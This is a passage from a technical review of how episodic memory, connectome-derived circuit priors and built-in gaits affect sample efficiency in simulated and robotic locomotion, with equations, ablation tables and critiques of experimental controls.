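Freire, Amil and Verschure made the comparison in *Sequential memory improves sample and memory efficiency in Episodic Control* (2021, revised 2024). Sequential Episodic Control (SEC) is closely related to DAC-ML and has the same three layers. Its reactive layer also explores at random.

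A small boost is enough to make the agent strongly prefer its current sequence. With the published settings, a memory that continues the sequence gets a boost of about 5%, and the agent ignores any memory that scores below 98% of the best. If the next event in the sequence matches the current view perfectly, it scores 1.05. A perfect match from any other sequence scores 1.00, only about 95% of that, so the agent ignores it. The agent therefore stays on the route as long as the world looks the way it remembers.

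SEC's rivals were DQN, two versions of model-free episodic control, a system called ERLAM that uses a network of linked memories to train a DQN, and SEC without the sequence preference. All of them attempted four Animal-AI tasks, with 20 runs of 5,000 episodes per task:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Double T-maze | Find a reward hidden by walls | Highest reward, and learned fastest |
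| Object permanence | Remember which hole a large reward fell into | Highest reward |
| Detour | Go around a transparent wall | Highest reward, by a wide margin |
| Cylinder | Enter a transparent or opaque cylinder | Equal or slightly ahead |

In the object permanence task, DQN and ERLAM seem to have collected a visible reward worth 1 point instead of the hidden one worth 3.

Freire and colleagues then limited the memory in the double T-maze. SEC performed 1.5 times as well as the version without the sequence preference when each could store 1,000 sequences, and 2.5 times as well when each could store 125. SEC with 125 sequences performed 1.2 times as well as the other version with 1,000. Removing other parts of the calculation, such as the discount for distance from the reward, reduced performance much less. Letting the agent forget its least rewarding memories helped slightly.

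These results are good evidence for the sequence preference, because the two versions of SEC were otherwise identical. The comparison with DQN is less informative. The researchers first trained SEC's autoencoder for 10,000 episodes of random exploration on each task, or about 10 million frames. The main runs lasted about 5 million frames, and only these were counted, so the count leaves out two thirds of SEC's experience. DQN had to learn to interpret the images during the main run. It also used its standard settings, which DeepMind had chosen for runs of 200 million frames, 40 times as long. The researchers did not compare SEC with any of the later general-purpose agents designed to learn from small amounts of data.

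The SEC paper also describes Episodic Backward Update, an earlier method that still trains a DQN but passes rewards back through a complete remembered episode at once. It matched DQN's average human-normalised score on several Atari games with 5% of the data. A learner can therefore get much of the benefit of remembering order without having a reflex layer or choosing its actions from memory.

### Later work on memory and layers

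Agents can also share memories. In *High-fidelity social learning via shared episodic memories enhances collaborative foraging* (Freire and Verschure, 2024), four SEC agents carried fruit to a nest in a small grid world. An agent could give a copy of a stored sequence to any other agent it could see. When the copies were accurate, sharing helped the group collect more fruit, and more frequent sharing helped more. When each element of a sequence had a 10% chance of being lost or altered, sharing brought no benefit. At that rate, at most 12% of 20-step sequences would arrive intact. Agents that could remember 20 steps did better than those that could remember 10, but remembering 30 gave no further improvement.

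*Learning From Failures* (2026) identifies efficient memory retrieval as the key bottleneck in episodic control. SEC measures how similar two compressed images are, but situations that look alike can call for different actions. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2026) uses knowledge from a large language model to make recall depend more on context. It learned two to six times as efficiently as the methods it was compared with in five text-based environments, and was the only one to solve a door-unlocking task, with a success rate above 90%. Its prior knowledge comes from a pretrained model instead of reflexes, and the model's training text does not count as experience in the environment.

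DAC has grown more elaborate. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026) describes five layers, from bodily needs at the bottom to reasoning about oneself and others at the top. The agent now uses its stored sequences to try out possible actions internally before it commits to one. The old threshold for switching on the contextual layer has become a measure of the agent's trust in its own model, and this trust falls faster than it recovers. The paper presents a theory of volition and agency with proposed tests, but no experiment on learning speed.

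In the same month, *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* (Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an early layer can help a later one learn. The researchers simulated a humanoid robot lying on its back under a rotating mobile and moving its hands towards random points, as a baby might. The lower layer learned to tell the robot's body from its surroundings by relating what the camera saw to the positions of the joints. The researchers then froze that layer and trained a second one to predict how the body would move.

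Training the layers in this order took about 98% fewer arithmetic operations than training the whole system together, though the system trained together was more accurate. Manneschi and colleagues also trained both layers simultaneously from the start, without using prediction errors to update the lower one. This version predicted the joint positions about as well as the staged one but was worse at predicting the body's appearance from vision alone. The lower layer is learned rather than pre-wired, and the robot receives no rewards. The random hand movements are the closest thing to a reflex in this system. Every version learned from them, so the study does not show how much experience they saved.

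## Worm, mammal and fly circuits used as control networks

Neuroscientists have mapped in detail some of the circuits that control animal bodies. Bhattasali, Zador and Engel (2022), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control*, copied one of these circuits into the policy network of a simulated swimmer. They call such a network a Neural Circuit Architectural Prior, or NCAP. The idea follows from Zador's argument for inborn wiring. The copied circuit in an NCAP is the policy itself, and training adjusts the strengths of its connections, whereas a DAC robot has a separate learner on top of its reflexes.

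Researchers have since built controllers from mammalian spinal circuits and from the wiring diagram of a fly's brain, and they usually compare them with an MLP. But besides its wiring, a copied circuit may include the right signs on its connections, good starting weights or a built-in rhythm, and any of these could explain why it learns faster.

### A swimming circuit from a worm

The worm *C. elegans* moves by sending bends down its body from head to tail. In each section of the body, B neurons sense how far the section ahead has bent. They excite the muscles on the same side and, through D neurons, inhibit the muscles on the opposite side, so each section copies the bend of the one ahead. Neurons that oscillate on their own start these bends.

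The simulated swimmer is a chain of six links with five joints. A joint's position q lies between −1 and 1, with positive values for a bend towards the back (dorsal, d) and negative values for a bend towards the belly (ventral, v). Every joint i has a module that computes

$$q_{i-1}^{d} = \max(q_{i-1}, 0), \qquad q_{i-1}^{v} = \max(-q_{i-1}, 0)$$

$$b_i^{d} = f\big(w_{\text{prop}}^{+}\, q_{i-1}^{d} + w_{\text{speed}}^{-}(1-s)\big)$$

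$$m_i^{d} = f\big(w_{\text{ipsi}}^{+}\, b_i^{d} + w_{\text{contra}}^{-}\, b_i^{v}\big)$$

$$\ddot{q}_i = \min(m_i^{d}, 1) - \min(m_i^{v}, 1)$$

Here b is the output of a B neuron, m is the output of a muscle, and the last line gives the joint's acceleration. The function f turns negative sums into zero. The speed signal s runs from 0 (stop) to 1 (full speed). The equations for the ventral side are the same with d and v exchanged. The D neurons have no equation because the negative weight w_contra represents their effect.

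The first joint has no joint ahead of it, so its B neurons receive a rhythm instead:

$$b_1^{d} = f\big(w_{\text{osc}}^{+}\, o^{d} + w_{\text{turn}}^{+}\, r + w_{\text{speed}}^{-}(1-s)\big)$$

The oscillator's output o^d is a square wave that stays at 1 for 30 steps and at 0 for the next 30. The ventral oscillator does the opposite. The signal r steers the swimmer to the right, and a matching signal on the ventral side steers it to the left.

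Training can change the size of a weight but can't make an excitatory weight negative or an inhibitory weight positive. All modules share the same weights, which start at +1 or −1.

Suppose the swimmer moves straight ahead at full speed with its starting weights. While o^d is 1, the first dorsal B neuron outputs 1 and the ventral one outputs 0. The dorsal muscle receives 1, and the ventral muscle receives −1, which f turns into 0, so the first joint accelerates towards the back. Once it has bent to 0.6, the second module's dorsal B neuron outputs 0.6, and the second joint accelerates the same way at 0.6. The third joint then follows the second, and the bend passes down the body. Meanwhile the oscillator switches sides, and the first joint starts to bend towards the belly. At half speed, every B neuron also receives −0.5, so a bend of 0.6 produces an acceleration of only 0.1 in the next joint.

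In straight swimming at full speed, the turning and speed terms are zero, so the network's only parameters are four trainable weights. The largest MLP in the comparison has two hidden layers of 256 units and 73,226 parameters.

Bhattasali and colleagues trained the worm circuit and the MLPs with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for 5 million steps, and with an evolutionary algorithm for 50 million. The worm circuit swam well before any training and then improved. It needed much less data than the MLPs, although the paper gives no single figure for the saving. The paper's figures for reward per parameter imply final scores of roughly 890 for the worm circuit, 930 for the largest MLP and 450 for the smallest, which has 74 parameters, so a small network is not enough by itself. The worm circuit ended slightly below the best MLPs partly because its wide waves often point its head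 away from the direction of travel, which lowers the reward.

The modules also make it easy to move the circuit to another body. After training it on a swimmer with five joints, the researchers added or removed modules to fit swimmers of many other lengths, which swam well without further training. Longer bodies did better than the original. An MLP cannot transfer this way because it has a fixed number of inputs and outputs.

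### Connection signs and the source of the gain

To find out which features mattered, Bhattasali and colleagues removed them in various combinations:

| Version of the swimmer's network | Result |
|---|---|
| Full circuit with 4 shared weights | Swims at once and learns quickly |
| Separate weights for every connection, 30 in all | Learns slightly less efficiently |
| Correct signs but random strengths | Starts badly, then learns |
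| Random signs that training can change | Fails to learn |
| Every possible connection added, with free signs | Learns, with a similar final score |

The last version is an ordinary MLP with three hidden layers of 12, 10 and 10 units. Setting most of its weights to zero would produce the worm circuit, which uses 30 of the 220 connections between the hidden layers.

The sparse circuit works because its few connections have the right signs. Its wiring alone does not explain the gain, since the circuit failed to learn well with free signs, while the dense network succeeded without the worm's wiring.

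The equations suggest why wrong signs do so much damage. In straight swimming, each B neuron has one input, which is never negative. If its weight starts out negative, f turns every signal into zero. Small changes to the weight then don't affect the swimmer's behaviour, so they give neither gradient descent nor an evolutionary algorithm any information about how to improve it. With separate weights, each of the ten B neurons has an even chance of starting with a negative weight, so only about one network in 1,000 would start with all ten working. Units in the dense network have many inputs, so they are much less likely to lose all their useful signals. Bhattasali and colleagues give a related explanation, that a dense network probably contains some smaller network that starts with suitable signs by chance.

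The ablation is weaker evidence about sample efficiency, because the reported similarity between the dense network and the worm circuit is in their final scores, not in how quickly they learned. The researchers also kept the oscillator, so the dense network apparently still received a rhythm, whereas the standard MLPs had to produce one from what they sensed. Some of the worm circuit's early lead may therefore come from the oscillator. A large MLP with the same square wave as an extra input would have tested this.

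The worm's wiring is still useful because it gives each weight a known role, which let the designers choose the right sign and strength in advance. It also makes the transfer to other body lengths possible.

### Rhythm circuits in the spinal cord

Mammals also have circuits that produce movement without detailed instructions from the brain. In classic experiments on decerebrate animals, researchers disconnected most of the brain from the spinal cord, yet the animals could still walk on a moving treadmill and switch gaits. Their spinal cords contain central pattern generators for walking, which the brain normally starts, stops and regulates.

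In a well-supported model that draws on data from cats and mice, each leg has two groups of neurons called half-centres. The flexor half-centre lifts the leg and swings it forward, and the extensor half-centre pushes it against the ground. Each inhibits the other, so they alternate. The flexor neurons fire in bursts by themselves, which keeps the rhythm going.

Connections between the legs determine the gait. Excitatory connections make two legs move together, and inhibitory ones make them alternate. A command from the brainstem changes both the speed of the rhythm and the balance among these connections, so the animal shifts from a walk to a trot and then to a bound as it speeds up.

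### A spinal circuit for a four-legged robot

In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2024) used this model to control the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with three joints per leg. Their controller has three main modules.

The rhythm generation module contains the half-centres and the connections between legs. Each flexor half-centre is an oscillator with a variable a that works like a small store of fuel:

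$$\frac{T_a}{4}\,\frac{da}{dt} = \begin{cases} -a & \text{while active} \\ 1-a & \text{while quiet} \end{cases}$$

The constant T_a sets the speed of the cycle. While the unit is active, a falls until it reaches a lower threshold and the unit switches off. Then a rises until it reaches an upper threshold and the unit switches on again. Input from other units and from the sensors shifts the thresholds, so the rhythm can speed up, slow down or synchronize with the legs.

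The afferent feedback module carries signals from each leg's sensors to its half-centres. Load on a foot, for example, can delay the next swing so that the robot does not lift a leg it is standing on. The pattern formation module turns the half-centres' outputs into target positions for the leg's joints. Both modules are single layers of weights. Some of these weights start at values based on known biology, and the unknown feedback connections start at zero.

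Training changes only the feedback and pattern layers. The researchers tuned the rhythm module by hand until it produced the right gaits, then froze it. They also fixed the brainstem command, because training otherwise tended to produce a bound, the fastest gait, even for slow tasks. The robot therefore needed less experience partly because the designers had already supplied its rhythm and leg coordination.

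The finished controller has 92 parameters, compared with 79,372 for an MLP with two layers of 256 units. It has 708 during training, because splitting each weight into a sum of several weights made learning easier. The parts can be added together afterwards without changing what the network computes.

Both networks learned in simulation by an evolutionary method, which tests many slightly altered copies of a network and moves its weights towards the better ones. The robot had to walk at 0.5 metres per second or run at 1 metre per second, on flat or bumpy ground. The spinal circuit performed much better than the MLP before training. On the hardest task, bumpy running, it reached its final level about 500 training rounds earlier than the MLP, which Bhattasali and colleagues count as 8 million steps. At 0.03 seconds per step, that is about 67 hours of robot time. The real difference may be larger,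 because their count implies 16,000 steps per round, whereas testing 256 altered copies in full 15-second episodes would take 128,000.

On flat ground, the spinal circuit scored slightly below the MLP by the end of training. Bhattasali and colleagues think the MLP raised its score by exploiting quirks of the simulator. In three training runs, the MLP learned one good gait, one limp and one shuffle along the floor, differences that the average curve does not show. The spinal circuit walked consistently and more naturally. MLPs with fewer parameters learned more slowly and reached lower scores, so the spinal circuit's advantage does not come from its small size.

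The researchers trained both controllers only in simulation, then tested them on a physical robot. With the MLP, the robot fell immediately and sometimes launched itself into a wall. With the spinal circuit, it walked in most trials, though less smoothly than in simulation. Even with an untrained version of the circuit, it stayed upright and made small stepping movements, so the circuit must have provided much of this stability before training.

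The comparison pits a complete controller, including its spinal wiring and two trainable layers, against a network with nothing built in. It does not show that a mammal's connections are better than a simpler rhythm chosen by an engineer, such as those produced by the trajectory generators used in robotics. To isolate the effect of the spinal wiring, the researchers would have needed to test a controller with the same two trainable layers and some other reliable gait rhythm.

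### A rat that learns to walk without imitation

Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (November 2026) extended the method to a simulated rat in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*. The rat has 38 controllable movements, of which the circuit uses 31. Earlier controllers for this body either imitated recordings of real rats or moved unnaturally. The new one learned from simple rewards for staying upright and matching a target speed. A single network stands, walks, trots and bounds, and it changes gait when the target speed rises, although it trained only at fixed speeds.

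The simulated rat's movement matches several measurements from real rats. As it speeds up, for instance, its feet spend less time on the ground but about the same time in the air. But its steps are too long at intermediate speeds.

The rhythm module again has hand-tuned, frozen weights, but as in the swimmer, their exact values seem to matter less than their signs and the presence of certain connections. When Bhattasali and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 50% of each weight and preserved the signs, trotting remained the most common gait at a medium speed. Silencing V0v and V0d, two cell types that make legs alternate, turned the trot into a bound, as it does in mice. Silencing two other populations left the trot intact.

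The circuit needed substantial redesign for the rat's body. The quadruped's version, adapted to the rat's joints, reached only about half the score. The circuit learned best when it drove the body through pairs of opposing, muscle-like springs and worst when it set the turning force at each joint directly.

The experiment was not designed to measure sample efficiency. Bhattasali and colleagues describe their MLPs as "scientific controls rather than benchmarks" and trained each one only once. They plotted scores against hours of computing time instead of steps in the environment. With the muscle-like springs, the rat circuit improved faster than an MLP trained by reinforcement learning, but both ended at about the same score. When the networks chose target positions for the joints, the MLP finished slightly ahead. Both MLPs moved much less naturally than the rat circuit.

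An MLP trained by the same evolutionary method as the rat circuit finished with lower scores under both kinds of control, which is some evidence that the structure helps for a given amount of experience. Training could still take up to 2.5 billion steps, or more than two years of simulated movement, because each of the 4,000 rounds tested 1,024 altered networks at six speeds for up to 100 steps per speed.

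### A fly's brain as a policy network

The worm and mammal controllers are simplified models of small circuits. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of an adult fly's brain. Its controller, FlyGM, has one node for each of roughly 140,000 neurons and moves a detailed simulated fly.

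Every neuron v has a state h_v made of 32 numbers. The weight of the connection from neuron u to neuron v is the number of excitatory synapses minus the number of inhibitory ones:

$$W_{vu} = N_{\text{exc}}(u,v) - N_{\text{inh}}(u,v)$$

At each step, a trained encoder compresses what the fly senses and passes the result to the sensory neurons. The network then updates all its neurons by message passing:

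$$M_t = W H_t, \qquad H_{t+1}[v] = f_\psi\big(\big[M_t[v]\,\|\,\eta_v\big]\big)$$

The matrix H_t holds all the neurons' states, so M_t[v] is the weighted sum of the states of the neurons that connect to v. If v receives ten excitatory synapses from a neuron whose state has 0.5 as its first number, and four inhibitory synapses from one whose state has 1 as its first number, the first number in the sum is 10 × 0.5 − 4 × 1 = 1. A small MLP, f_ψ, combines this sum with η_v, a list of trained numbers that describe properties of neuron v, such as how excitable it is. All neurons share the same f_ψ. A trained decoder turns the states of the output neurons into movements.

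The synaptic weights in W stay fixed, but the encoder, the decoder, f_ψ and the neuron descriptions are all learned. The connectome also omits the nerve cord, which contains many of a fly's leg circuits, so the decoder has to replace those circuits.

Jin and colleagues trained FlyGM in two stages, first to imitate recordings of an expert controller and then to improve by reinforcement learning. They trained three other networks the same way. The first was a rewired connectome, in which pairs of connections had swapped targets. If a connects to b and c connects to d, then after a swap a connects to d and c connects to b. This changes which neurons are connected but preserves each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. The second was a random graph with as many neurons and connections as the fly's brain, and the third was an MLP with four layers of 512 units.

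The table gives the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees. It includes two versions of FlyGM with parts removed. The turns are at 3 centimetres per second.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turn, 4 rad/s | Turn, 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM without synaptic weights | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| FlyGM without synaptic weights or neuron descriptions | 5.00 | 6.59 | 8.52 | 13.23 |
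| Rewired connectome | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| MLP | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

On the hardest turn, FlyGM's error is 8.29 degrees, compared with 13.55 for the rewired connectome and 13.90 for the MLP. But the rewired and random networks were unweighted, with every connection set to a strength of one, so they lacked both the synapse counts and the distinction between excitation and inhibition. The unweighted FlyGM is a fairer comparison, and its error is 11.00. Of the 5.26 degrees that separate FlyGM from the rewired network, 2.71 therefore come from the weights and 2.55 from the wiring.

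In the easier conditions, the wiring accounts for most of the difference. Removing the weights had no meaningful effect when the fly walked straight at 2 centimetres per second, and the unweighted FlyGM still beat the rewired network by almost three degrees. The neuron descriptions matter too. With both the descriptions and the weights removed, FlyGM's error on the hardest turn was 13.23, practically the same as the rewired network's.

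The evidence on learning speed comes from the imitation stage, where FlyGM matched the expert more closely than the other networks after the same number of gradient updates. Jin and colleagues call this better sample efficiency, but gradient updates don't measure steps in the environment. All the networks learned from the same recordings, so the result shows that FlyGM fitted existing data with less training. The comparison at the reinforcement learning stage covers only final performance, so how much experience FlyGM saved there remains unknown.

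The recordings came from a pretrained controller, and the comparison does not count the experience used to train it. That controller was an MLP with four layers of 512 units, so a generic network of that size can evidently learn to walk well, even though the MLP in the comparison did not do so with this training. For flight, FlyGM also had a ready-made wing-beat pattern and learned only to adjust it.

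### Rewired networks as controls

A rewired connectome is a more informative control than an MLP because it shares many properties with the original, but rewiring still changes several properties at once. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) measured 20 rewired versions of a fly connectome and found that they had far fewer two-way connections than the original and shorter paths from sensory neurons to output neurons.

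Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, tested how much such shortcuts matter. Park evolved simulated animals that search for food by smell, using either a simplified fly connectome or rewired versions of it. In the real wiring, only 0.012% of the output from the smell receptors goes directly to the neurons that command movement. Standard rewiring raised that share to about 10.6%.

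The experiment detected no difference between the real and rewired networks in fitness averaged over all 600 generations. By the end, the real network was about 0.2 points behind; for comparison, it scored around 2.4 in a related test. The deficit almost disappeared when Park kept all connections from sensory neurons and to movement neurons and rewired only the rest. Adding shortcuts to the real connectome raised its fitness by 0.44, and fitness improved in all ten runs. A direct path from smell to movement works like a reflex, which was useful in this simple world.

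FlyGM's task is different, and its real wiring did better than the rewired version. But the rewired version may also contain shortcuts, which could have helped or harmed its performance. Jin and colleagues do not report how rewiring changed the paths from the senses to the output neurons.

Starting weights can also give the real wiring a false advantage. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a model of the fly's visual system to judge the direction of a moving edge. When the real wiring and a random graph both started from weights that an earlier network had learned with the real wiring, their errors after five updates were 0.514 and 0.698. The difference fell to 0.002, slightly in favour of the random graph, when both started from the same random weights. A rewired network that preserved each neuron's number of connections also matched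 the real one.

This is a limited null result on learning speed. Dhiman followed training for only five or ten updates, and the task involved no movement. The rewiring was also light, with about 0.17 swaps per connection. Each swap changes two connections, so at least two thirds of the original wiring remained. The light rewiring does not affect the comparison with the fully random graph.

A related problem arises when researchers choose settings that a connectome does not specify, such as how excitable each neuron is. Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that researchers often tune these settings until the real wiring works, then reuse them for the rewired versions. Liu compared this practice with tuning each network separately in three models of fly circuits. Two claims held up under both methods: learning improves when separate dopamine signals carry reward and punishment,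 and the layout of the fly's compass circuit is necessary for a stable internal signal of the direction the fly faces.

*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Yad on the fly compass. After training, the real wiring held a heading better than 24 of 30 rewired networks, which is not enough to rule out chance. All 30 rewired networks were better than the real wiring at updating the heading during turns. The paper suggests that heavily rewired networks can store a heading in a distorted way that works in short tests, which may be why they did so well without the real layout.

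The placement of strong and weak connections can matter more than the wiring. It accounted for about half of FlyGM's advantage on the hardest turn. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in networks based on human brain scans, keeping the connections fixed and training only a simple output layer. For adult brains, the placement of strong and weak connections explained most of the advantage over rewired networks. For newborns, the wiring itself had a large effect, but an artificial network with mostly local connections and a few long ones did as well or better. A general principle of organisation may therefore give the same benefit as a detailed copy of a brain.

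These studies show that a single set of rewired controls cannot establish why a connectome did better. They do not overturn FlyGM's result, because none of them repeats its walking task.

### FlyCNS and the two-number connectome prior

*FlyCNS* (Zhang, Lin and Lu, 2026) takes much less from the fly. Its controller for the Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, gives each leg its own small network and adds a central coordinator. A communication budget limits the messages between the legs and the coordinator, so the system has to learn which ones are worth sending.

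The connectome contributes two numbers. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the connections are between the fly's legs and brain in each direction. From this they derived a target of 55.4% of messages going up to the coordinator and 44.6% going down to the legs. A penalty during training encourages the robot to keep to this split:

$$0.01 \times D_{\text{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, p)$$

Here ρ is the robot's actual split, p is the fly's, and D_KL measures how far apart they are. The penalty is very weak, at about 0.00006 for an even split.

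With a nominal limit of 25% of full communication, FlyCNS scored 0.88 for following commands, where 1 is perfect. A system that sent messages on a fixed schedule scored 0.55, and one that learned when to send them scored 0.44. But the trained FlyCNS sent 44% of its messages up and 56% down, roughly the reverse of the fly's split, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to that split. FlyCNS also began training with full communication and tightened the limit gradually, which may have helped more.

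The results show no saving in experience. Every run lasted 206 million steps, and FlyCNS did not lead early in training. With communication limited to 25%, it scored 0.08 after 92 million steps, 0.55 after 115 million and 0.86 after 161 million. The early score was low partly because the training schedule had not yet given the robot practice with so few messages. Zhang and colleagues report no run with a prior from another source, such as an even split, so their experiment cannot show whether the fly's numbers helped.

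## Robots learning to walk with and without a built-in gait

Engineers can build a gait into a robot by writing a short program that moves its feet in a regular cycle, which a learner can then adjust. The program does not need to copy the circuit that produces an animal's gait. Since 2022, deep reinforcement learning agents with no built-in gait have become a serious alternative, learning to walk on physical robots in an hour or less.

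Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, explain how a built-in gait might reduce the amount of searching a learner has to do. A learner without one begins by moving every joint independently, and in a complicated body almost none of those movements achieve anything. If a lower-level controller already coordinates the joints, the learner can search among whole movements.

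### Adjusting a ready-made gait

Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, worked with the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Their trajectory generator moves each leg in a loop with a given frequency, stride length and walking height. It gets no feedback from the robot, so it cannot produce stable forward walking by itself. A learned policy provides the feedback. At each step the policy sets the three parameters and adds a correction to the generator's target for each motor:

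$$u = u_{\text{tg}} + u_{\text{fb}}$$

The policy has seven inputs: four readings of the body's tilt and rotation, the desired speed, and two numbers that give the generator's position in its cycle. With 11 outputs, a linear policy needs only 77 weights. Some of these policies learned to follow a changing target speed in fewer than 1,000 trials of at most 25 seconds each, or under seven hours of simulated walking. Several also worked on the physical robot.

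Without the generator, the same learning algorithms produced robots that walked but could not keep up with the target speed. Removing the generator also removed a clock. These policies have no memory, so without a clock they cannot easily track which part of a stride the robot is in. In a toy problem, tracing a distorted figure eight, adding a time signal improved the plain learner, but it still performed worse than the full system. The walking experiment did not test the plain learner with a time signal. The count of 1,000 trials also excludes the work Iscen and colleagues did beforehand to optimise the walking generator.

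### Learning only the correction

Adding a learned correction to a controller's output is called residual learning. In its basic form the controller is fixed:

$$a = \pi_H(s) + \pi_\theta(s)$$

Here π_H is the hand-made controller and π_θ is the learned correction. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), the agent records only its own part of the action, so the controller is effectively part of the environment and any standard learning algorithm can learn the correction.

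Suppose a robot arm must push a peg into a hole somewhere on a board 100 millimetres square, and succeeds if it comes within 2 millimetres of the centre. If it tries random positions, about one attempt in 800 succeeds. Suppose instead that a hand-made controller aims at the hole but always misses by 3 millimetres because of a misaligned camera. A learner that can shift the aim by up to 5 millimetres in each direction only has to search an area 10 millimetres square, so about one random attempt in eight succeeds. The reward for walking usually depends on speed, so a robot whose controller already moves it slowly forward receives some reward on its first trial.

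In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) added learned corrections to existing controllers and tested them on six simulated manipulation tasks. The corrections consistently improved the controllers and made it possible to solve long tasks with rare rewards on which reinforcement learning alone failed.

The correction must start small, or it will spoil a working controller. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) describes a network whose initial outputs were close to zero. For the first million steps, its designers held the correction at exactly zero and trained only the value estimates.

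### One oscillator for each leg

Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2022), in *CPG-RL*, used simple central pattern generators to control the Unitree A1, a robot with 12 joints. Each leg has an oscillator with an amplitude r and a phase θ:

$$\ddot{r} = a\left(\tfrac{a}{4}(\mu - r) - \dot{r}\right), \qquad \dot{\theta} = \omega$$

The policy chooses μ, the amplitude that r moves towards, and ω, the speed of the cycle. For walking straight ahead, the foot's position relative to the hip is

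$$x = -d\,(r-1)\cos\theta, \qquad z = -h + g\sin\theta$$

where d is the maximum step length, h is the height of the body, and g is how high the foot lifts during a swing. (A different constant replaces g while the foot is on the ground.) With h at 30 centimetres and g at 6, the foot is 6 centimetres off the floor halfway through its swing. With r = 1 the robot steps in place, and with r = 2 it takes full-length steps. A third variable turns the step sideways, so the policy outputs 12 numbers for the four legs, 100 times a second.

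In the quadruped circuit model, the designers set the coordination between the legs in advance. Bellegarda and Ijspeert instead left the oscillators unconnected, and the policy learned an approximate trot. In *Visual CPG-RL* (2022), a later paper on walking with vision, Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert found that connecting the oscillators helped robots cope with noise and delayed sensing.

*CPG-RL* gives little evidence that oscillators reduce the experience needed for learning. A policy that set the joint angles directly, trained with the same network and learning settings, earned similar returns as training progressed. The oscillators mainly improved the resulting gaits and their transfer to the physical robot. With the same six-term reward, the direct policy learned unnatural gaits that exploited the simulator. The oscillator policy transferred to the robot, which walked with 13.75 kilograms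 on its back, more than its own weight, although the training loads were at most 5 kilograms. The oscillator policy needed only foot contacts as outside information to walk forward, whereas the direct policy learned nothing from them alone. As with the trajectory generator, though, only the oscillator policy had a clock.

### Tuning a gait to one body

Felix Ruppert and Alexander Badri-Spröwitz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gave the robot dog Morti a pattern generator and reflexes, with no neural network to train. An algorithm adjusts how far and how fast its legs swing and how long each foot stays down. At first the robot walks but stumbles. Foot sensors detect when each foot lands, and the algorithm uses this to bring the landing times closer to the ones the generator predicts. The algorithm only has to fit an existing gait to the robot's body, and Cyber Valley's *Robot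 dog learns to walk in one hour* reports that Morti learned to walk smoothly in about an hour, without a model of its legs, motors or springs.

Zhang, Bellegarda and colleagues (2024), in *Online Optimization of Central Pattern Generators for Quadruped Locomotion*, describe the hour Morti took to learn to walk as simulated time, whereas Cyber Valley's account describes the physical robot. Their own method tuned eight parameters of a pattern generator on a real Unitree Go1 in under three minutes. Each trial lasts 4.5 seconds, so the tuning took at most 40 trials.

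Both projects used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters. In the 2024 method, the next trial uses the settings with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted score} + \beta \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Suppose one group of settings has a predicted score of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and a second has 0.50 and 0.20. With β = 1 the totals are 0.65 and 0.70, so the robot tries the second, less familiar group. With β = 0.2 they are 0.61 and 0.54, so it tries the first, safer group. The algorithm lowers β as it gathers data. It also records the robot's speed, so it can rescore old trials when the target speed changes. Bayesian optimisation works best with few parameters, so a designer must first reduce walking to a handful of numbers.

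### Learning to walk in 20 minutes

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained the A1 without a built-in gait, a simulator or demonstrations. A network with random initial weights chose target angles for the 12 joints 20 times a second. After five minutes the robot was inching forward, and after ten it took large steps but lost its balance. It walked within 20,000 time steps, or about 20 minutes including interruptions. The researchers repeated this four times on a padded floor, and the robot also learned on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

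One reason is that the algorithm made 20 updates to its value network after every step. Reusing data this heavily can make value estimates unstable, so Smith and colleagues added normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network in a steady range. In simulation, making 20 updates without any stabilising measure took about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed. Using an ensemble of value networks reduced that by about 5,000 steps, and normalisation reduced it by more.

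In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) set the same robot a harder task. It started on its back, rolled over within five minutes, stood up 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. Their agent learns a world model from the robot's experience, then practises on imagined sequences of 16 steps. SAC, a standard algorithm used for comparison, learned only to roll over. Smith and colleagues' robot learned to walk quickly with a method built on SAC, so a world model is not necessary for fast learning. However, their robot had an easier start, and the DayDreamer result comes from a single run.

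The table uses figures that Smith and colleagues compiled for learning on physical robots. It includes results from *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues trained a Minitaur without a built-in gait, and from a 2019 run in which Yang's group used a trajectory generator.

| Run | Robot | What the policy sets | Real steps | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
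| Haarnoja and colleagues | Minitaur | Joint targets | 160,000 | 2 hours |
| Yang's group | Minitaur | Trajectory generator settings | 45,000 | 10 minutes |
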